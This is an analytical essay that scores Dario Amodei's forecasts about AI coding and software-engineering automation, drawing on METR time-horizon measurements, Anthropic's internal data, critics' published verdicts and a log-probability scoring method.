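In February 2026, AI was well short of doing 90% of software engineering tasks end to end, the third step on Amodei's spectrum. The newest Claude model could complete about half of the well-defined test tasks that take a person a day or more, and models generally do worse on messier work. By late 2026, AI could probably do most of the tasks that Anthropic's engineers gave it, but it still did worse than people on some work that takes judgement. Demand for software engineers had not fallen by close to 90%.

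### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how much work AI can do without help is METR's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the two hours are the expert's working time, not the model's. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

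METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the version of the test in use at the time of the interview. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

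For Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model when the interview came out, *h* is 11 hours and 59 minutes, according to METR (2026). This figure reflects METR's correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the results of recent models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the model's 80% horizon at about one hour. A curve through those two points gives Opus 4.6 a 73% chance of completing a two-hour task, 56% for an eight-hour task and 34% for one that takes a 40-hour week. Its chance reaches 90% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. This curve may underestimate the model's chances on short tasks, because other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon to as much as two hours.

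The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the figure to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from high scores on a few AI research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not used in training. Errors in the human times probably inflate the 12-hour figure too, and a rough correction for them gives 7 hours and 38 minutes.

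Cotra also gives a simpler result that doesn't depend on a curve. The test included 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, which is impressive for an AI but not good enough for a human engineer to keep their job.

### What the test leaves out

METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, so they resemble work for a freelancer who has never seen the project. In the online shop's refund project, such a task might be writing a function that calculates refunds and passes a set of tests. The shop's own engineer might also have to find out which payment system handled an old order and ask the finance department whether customers can get cash back for gift cards.

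The original time horizon study found that AI did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its output as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still lack documentation or be so tangled that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain it.

One of the study's main authors lists further gaps in a post for METR (2026). None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person. Time horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require AI to look at a screen and use a computer. Amodei counted testing features as part of end-to-end engineering, and testing many products means clicking through them as a customer would.

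Amodei had a partial answer to the complaint about context. He told Patel that people rarely complained about Claude being unfamiliar with their codebase, because it can read the code at the start of a task, whereas a new employee might need six months to learn it. But reading the code doesn't help with information that isn't in it, such as the reason for an unusual refund rule that two people agreed on in conversation years ago.

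Reliability also matters. Suppose a project consists of five one-hour tasks, each depending on the one before, and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If nobody checks its work, it has only a 33% chance of getting the whole project right. Engineers can catch many of the mistakes, but then they are still doing part of the job.

### Open-ended tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic has published results from real work, including problems where the engineer didn't know what the solution would look like. In a June 2026 report, it divided Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as successful if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% for May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

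In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

The 76% has two main weaknesses. First, engineers choose which tasks to give Claude, and if they don't give it the ones they expect it to fail, its success rate will be higher than it would be across the whole job. Second, the judge is itself a Claude model and may overrate Claude's work. It could consider users' corrections, but a user might not notice a mistake until weeks after the session. These problems cast more doubt on the 76% than on the improvement, because a judge that always overrated Claude's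 work would have raised the earlier figure too.

Claude's code had also been getting better. Anthropic says many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. They considered whether the code worked and whether another engineer could understand it and build on it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change before it joins the codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed those bugs.

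### Was AI "almost there" in February 2026?

The success rate on open-ended tasks was 26% in November 2025. If it rose steadily to 76% in May, it was about 50% when Patel published the interview. METR's test also gives about 50% for well-defined tasks that take a day and a half. The two figures measure different things, but both are well below 90%.

Todd reports that Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. None thought that Opus 4.6 could. One thought that Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months later, already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question further with the researchers.

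So "We're already almost there" was wrong as a description of what AI could do that month. It makes more sense as a remark about timing, since Amodei went on to say he expected to get there in one or two years. But Patel had asked about the present, and Amodei's answer overstated how much of a software engineer's job Claude could do.

### Late 2026

In May 2026 METR warned that its test couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

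Horizons that long might be enough for whole projects. Cotra points out that people usually split a project of several months into pieces of a few weeks or less. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might plan the work and others carry it out, however big the project was. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that a junior developer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't automatically become able to guide a project with a million lines of code.

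The early growth in AI time horizons is also a poor guide to how fast AI will master longer tasks, because some of it came easily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

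In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI was still improving exponentially in some areas but was weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

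Newsroom America describes another task, in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's use of Claude to judge Claude, although judging whether code works may be easier than judging whether an argument does.

These tasks are relevant to automating AI research, so Anthropic's data is better evidence of whether AI can fix a crash. A Claude Code session can also count as a success if the engineer got what they asked for, even if they then spend an hour polishing it, whereas METR's staff judged whether the tests that AI designed were useful. An AI could do most of what engineers ask and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

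Internal data from other AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate how much real work AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours would therefore reach 80% success only on OpenAI tasks up to about one hour long. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and the comparison covers research tasks, but a gap that large is hard to explain by estimation error alone.

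AI has made some progress on judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that was shown how each session ended rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%. This suggests that AI can increasingly help with decisions that Amodei counted as part of the job. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

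### Demand for software engineers

The last step Amodei described was a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. Anthropic was still adding staff in early 2026, even though it has given AI more of its coding than almost any other company has.

Todd estimates that Claude can do a one-hour coding task for about 30 cents, compared with about $30 for a person, so price doesn't explain why companies still hire engineers. If AI could do the whole job at anything like that price, most companies would have a strong reason to stop. They might take a year or two to act on it, as Amodei's argument about diffusion implies, but the simpler explanation for the continued hiring is that they still need engineers for the work AI does badly.

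Anthropic wrote in June that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. If that were true of software teams and demand for software stayed the same, companies would need 90% fewer engineers. But Anthropic gave no figures to support the claim, which is hard to reconcile with its view that AI had not yet doubled Anthropic's own pace.

Even a large fall in hiring wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because software companies also hire less when borrowing gets more expensive or after hiring too many people. The evidence would be stronger if engineering jobs disappeared faster at companies that use coding agents heavily than at similar companies that don't, while both kept producing as much software.

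### When the new forecasts fall due

At Davos, Amodei forecast that a model might soon do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work. The forecast period began on 20 July 2026 and ends on 20 January 2027.

A fair test would start with everything several ordinary software teams did in a month, including tasks they wouldn't think of giving to AI. A model would get the same documents and access as the engineers, and other engineers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. "Most" should mean more than half of the work, measured by the time it takes people, because counting tasks equally would give short ones too much weight. If a team did 80 one-hour tasks and 20 ten-hour tasks, a model that could do only the short ones would complete 80% of the tasks but 29% of the work.

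Nobody appears to have run such a test. By early December 2026, about six weeks before the forecast's deadline, its "most" part looked plausible for teams like Anthropic's and less certain elsewhere. The "all" part looked very unlikely to come true in time, given how models performed on METR's tasks that required judgement.

The forecast from the interview comes due between 13 February 2027 and 13 February 2028. It is harder to meet than the Davos forecast, which a model could meet while engineers still chose the goals. Amodei told Patel that end-to-end work included setting technical direction, so a model would have to run a real software project for months, deciding what to build as well as building it, and do about as well as a good team of engineers. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was still much weaker than people at choosing goals, in engineering as well as research.

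## How have others judged the prediction, and how should it be scored?

Almost everyone who published a verdict on the 90% forecast, including people sympathetic to Amodei, thought it had failed. They disagreed more about whether he had been honest about the miss. The failure counts against him as a forecaster, but one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

### The published verdicts

Journalists who checked the forecast in September 2025 read it as covering all code. The Information called it a failure a few days before the six months were up. Claude, which gave the forecast an F, estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, told the reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90% of front-end code, the code for what people see on a website or app. He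 thought its share of back-end code was much lower.

Ross Kelly of ITPro took Amodei to have predicted a change across the industry, and wrote that it "hasn't yet materialized". He acknowledged that it would be extremely hard to measure how much code AI writes across many industries. Some of his evidence didn't measure this. For example, he cited a survey in which 46% of developers said they didn't trust the accuracy of AI's output, but developers can use code from a tool they don't trust and fix it afterwards.

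Jessica Taylor grades AI forecasts every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked Amodei's prediction "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines of code, for example, was not a relevant metric. She didn't say which metric she used, so her verdict is hard to check.

Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025. The only one she called fully correct came from Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, who had predicted what AI would fail to do. Nine of the others, including Amodei's, expected too much of AI, so his kind of mistake was common among them. She warns that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking short-term forecasts, so her sample doesn't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic.

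Even on the reading that was kinder to Amodei, which covered only Anthropic's code, Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the forecast "probably false".

Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that the prediction was "still clearly wrong", largely because Amodei had overestimated how fast people would adopt the tools. But he thought Amodei had been less wrong than people who expected little from AI coding.

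Fore quotes IBM's Arvind Krishna as saying AI could write 20–30% of code. That was about right at Amodei's deadline, but DX's average passed 50% in the second quarter of 2026, so anyone who had treated Krishna's figure as a limit would soon have been wrong too.

Gruber of Daring Fireball gave the most favourable verdict on the 90% figure. He thought it was probably right or even too low by March 2026, six months after the forecast's deadline. But he called Amodei's remarks "too facile" because they left out all the code that nobody would have written without AI.

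Nobody appears to have argued in print that the forecast came true on time for code in general. The strongest support for Amodei comes from programmers describing their own work. In January 2026 Fortune quoted an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who had posted, "100%, I don't write code anymore". The post indicates how much some individuals relied on AI four months after the deadline, but it doesn't show what most programmers were doing.

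### Was Amodei honest about the miss?

Greenblatt was less worried about Amodei's overly aggressive forecasts than about him not admitting when they were wrong. His main example was the exchange with Benioff, in which Amodei narrowed his claim to many teams without making clear that this contradicted his first answer. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei has an incentive to make his forecasts look accurate and AI progress look fast. He therefore advised against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks unless something more official backs them up, even on a simple question like how much of Anthropic's code AI writes.

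Greenblatt thinks this matters because Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risks from AI depends partly on people believing what it says about its models. If government officials have learned to treat the company's claims as marketing, they may ignore a future warning from it that AI has become much more dangerous. He also sees a wider pattern of Anthropic's leaders leaving convenient misconceptions uncorrected, such as a belief among staff that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI. He gives no evidence for that pattern in the post, and an exaggeration about code isn't enough to establish it.

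In Amodei's defence, he qualified his claim as soon as Benioff asked about it. Greenblatt grants that a careful reader of the whole exchange could get roughly the right idea. But Amodei dropped the qualification when he spoke to Patel four months later. The claim was closer to the truth by then, though he had also had time to find out the company-wide figure.

Another defence is that critics often misquoted Amodei, as *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* did. Greenblatt also grants that people often misinterpret Amodei. Even Mowshowitz, who went through the interview point by point, seems to have thought Amodei was claiming that models already did all of today's software engineering tasks at Anthropic, which Amodei had only listed as a later step. But most critics quoted the 90% and the six months correctly, and that part of his prediction failed.

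Mowshowitz also thinks the boldness of the forecast is a sign of honesty. If everyone else says five years and you privately expect three to six months, you can say two years and still look clever if you're right. Giving your actual estimate risks embarrassment for little extra credit. But Amodei's company had just released a coding tool, which makes this argument less convincing, because a prediction of two years would have attracted much less attention.

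Amodei's estimate that AI was making Anthropic 15–20% faster is better evidence of his honesty. Mowshowitz didn't believe the number was that small, but pointed out that giving one so low was "against his interests". Amodei probably believed his forecast when he made it, but he has been less straightforward about how it turned out.

Greenblatt worried that his criticism might discourage people from making specific predictions. He said he would go out of his way to praise AI company chief executives who made meaningful short-term ones, and he wanted more forecasts with clear tests covering the next three to 12 months. If Amodei had said only that AI would change programming a lot, nobody could have called him wrong, but his prediction wouldn't have shown how soon he expected the change.

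He still wants forecasters to admit their misses. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he discusses Anthropic's much larger forecast that "powerful AI", at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025 he gave this about a 6% chance. He feared that Anthropic would admit a miss late instead of revising the forecast during 2026.

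Amodei loosened the date in February 2026. He told Patel that 2026 or 2027 was a "hunch" and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He also described arrival within one to two years, or maybe one to three, as "more like a 50/50 thing". That range allows for dates as late as February 2029, but he didn't present it as a change of mind.

### Whose code, which code and by when?

To score the coding forecast, you have to settle the two things that Amodei left open, which are whose code it covered and which code counts. The result depends on both:

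| Whose code | Which code | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional programmers everywhere | Merged | 90% | 10 September 2025 | Failed by a wide margin |
| Everyone | Every line generated | 90% | 10 September 2025 | Probably failed, but nobody has counted |
| Anthropic | Merged | 90% | 10 September 2025 | Probably failed |
| Anthropic | All useful code, including scripts | 90% | 10 September 2025 | Uncertain |
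| Some Anthropic teams and customers | Merged | 90% | 10 September 2025 | Probably came true |
| Professional programmers everywhere | Merged | Perhaps essentially all | 10 March 2026 | Didn't happen, but he only said it might |

Whoever scores the prediction has to choose a reading of it without looking at the results. If AI had been writing 90% of merged code everywhere, it would almost certainly have been doing so on some Anthropic teams too, so a forecaster who can choose afterwards only needs the easiest reading to come true. Suppose the forecast had a 5% chance of coming true for programmers everywhere and a 95% chance for at least some Anthropic teams. Letting Amodei choose afterwards would raise his chance of being judged right from 5% to about 95%.

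Critics could cheat in the opposite direction by insisting on the reading that is hardest to satisfy. The fairest reading is the one most listeners would have understood when Amodei made the prediction, which is in the first row of the table. He was using the reading in the fifth row when he said the forecast had come true "at least at some places".

Forecasters can avoid most of this trouble by saying what they will count. Greenblatt worked out the milestones Anthropic should expect to see along the way if it was right about powerful AI. One was that by March 2026, AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take one of the company's engineers a day. Anthropic could test this by picking engineering tasks at random and having AI try them. People would still argue about what counts as success, but far less than they do about "90% of the code".

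### Scoring it as a probability

A verdict of true or false ignores how sure the forecaster was. Someone who gave the forecast a 55% chance and someone who gave it 99% were both wrong, but the second made a much worse mistake. One way to account for this is to compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened, using a logarithm:

Lead in bits = log₂(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

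A lead of one bit means the first forecaster gave the actual outcome twice as much probability as the second did. Each additional bit doubles that ratio.

Amodei didn't give a probability, so Greenblatt inferred one. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei thought AI had a 50% chance of writing 90% of code within about four and a half months. The chance within six months would then be higher, perhaps 65%, leaving a 35% chance that the prediction would fail.

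If a rival had given the forecast, for illustration, a 75% chance of failing, the rival would now lead Amodei by log₂(0.75 / 0.35), or about 1.1 bits, because the forecast failed. Using the Anthropic reading, Greenblatt guessed that he would have gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei. If the forecast had come true, Amodei would have led the rival by log₂(0.65 / 0.25), or about 1.4 bits.

A lead of 1.1 bits is a reason to change your mind a little. If you had thought Amodei and the rival equally likely to understand AI progress better, you would now favour the rival by about 2.1 to 1, a 68% chance. But if you had favoured Amodei by 4 to 1 because of his earlier record, you would still favour him by almost 2 to 1.

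One miss is weak evidence because even a perfect judge of probabilities gets 35 out of every 100 such forecasts wrong. If the rival and Amodei kept disagreeing by this much, and the rival's probabilities were exactly right, the rival would gain only about 0.48 bits per forecast on average. At that rate, it would take about nine forecasts for the evidence to favour the rival by 20 to 1. The forecasts would need to cover fairly separate topics, because several forecasts about how soon AI will take over coding are likely to fail together.

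The result depends on how confident you think Amodei was. If he was 65% confident, even a rival who was certain the forecast would fail could outscore him by only 1.5 bits. But "I think we'll be there" could easily mean 90%, and then the rival who gave failure 75% would lead by 2.9 bits, enough to turn even odds between the two into 7.5 to 1 in the rival's favour.

The twelve-month forecast lowers Amodei's score much less because he said "may". If that meant a 30% chance, he gave failure a 70% chance, and a rival who gave failure 95% would score only 0.4 bits better. People who left out the "may" made the miss look much worse than it was.

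### His 2023 forecast to Patel

Amodei did better with a forecast he made in August 2023. Patel asked him when AI would be roughly human-level, and Amodei said that a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human", even after an hour or so of conversation, "could happen in two or three years", or between August 2025 and August 2026.

In the 2026 interview, Patel told Amodei he had been right. But Patel remembered a firmer forecast that was harder to meet, in which "we should expect" models that are "hard to tell" apart from an educated person. Mowshowitz thinks it's very easy to tell them apart, though he says he can have at least as good a conversation with an AI on most topics. So the forecast came true roughly as Amodei had worded it, but arguably not as Patel remembered it. The word "could" also made the forecast easy to defend, as "may" did for the twelve-month one.

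Patel said he still felt unsatisfied, because he had expected a model that good to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that such a model might not seriously change how the economy works, partly because of "mysterious frictions" that appear when a company tries to fit a chatbot into its work.

The 2023 forecast was about how good a model would be, so it could come true as soon as one company built such a model. The 90% forecast also depended on adoption, and the frictions Amodei had described to Patel were a good reason to expect adoption to take longer than six months.
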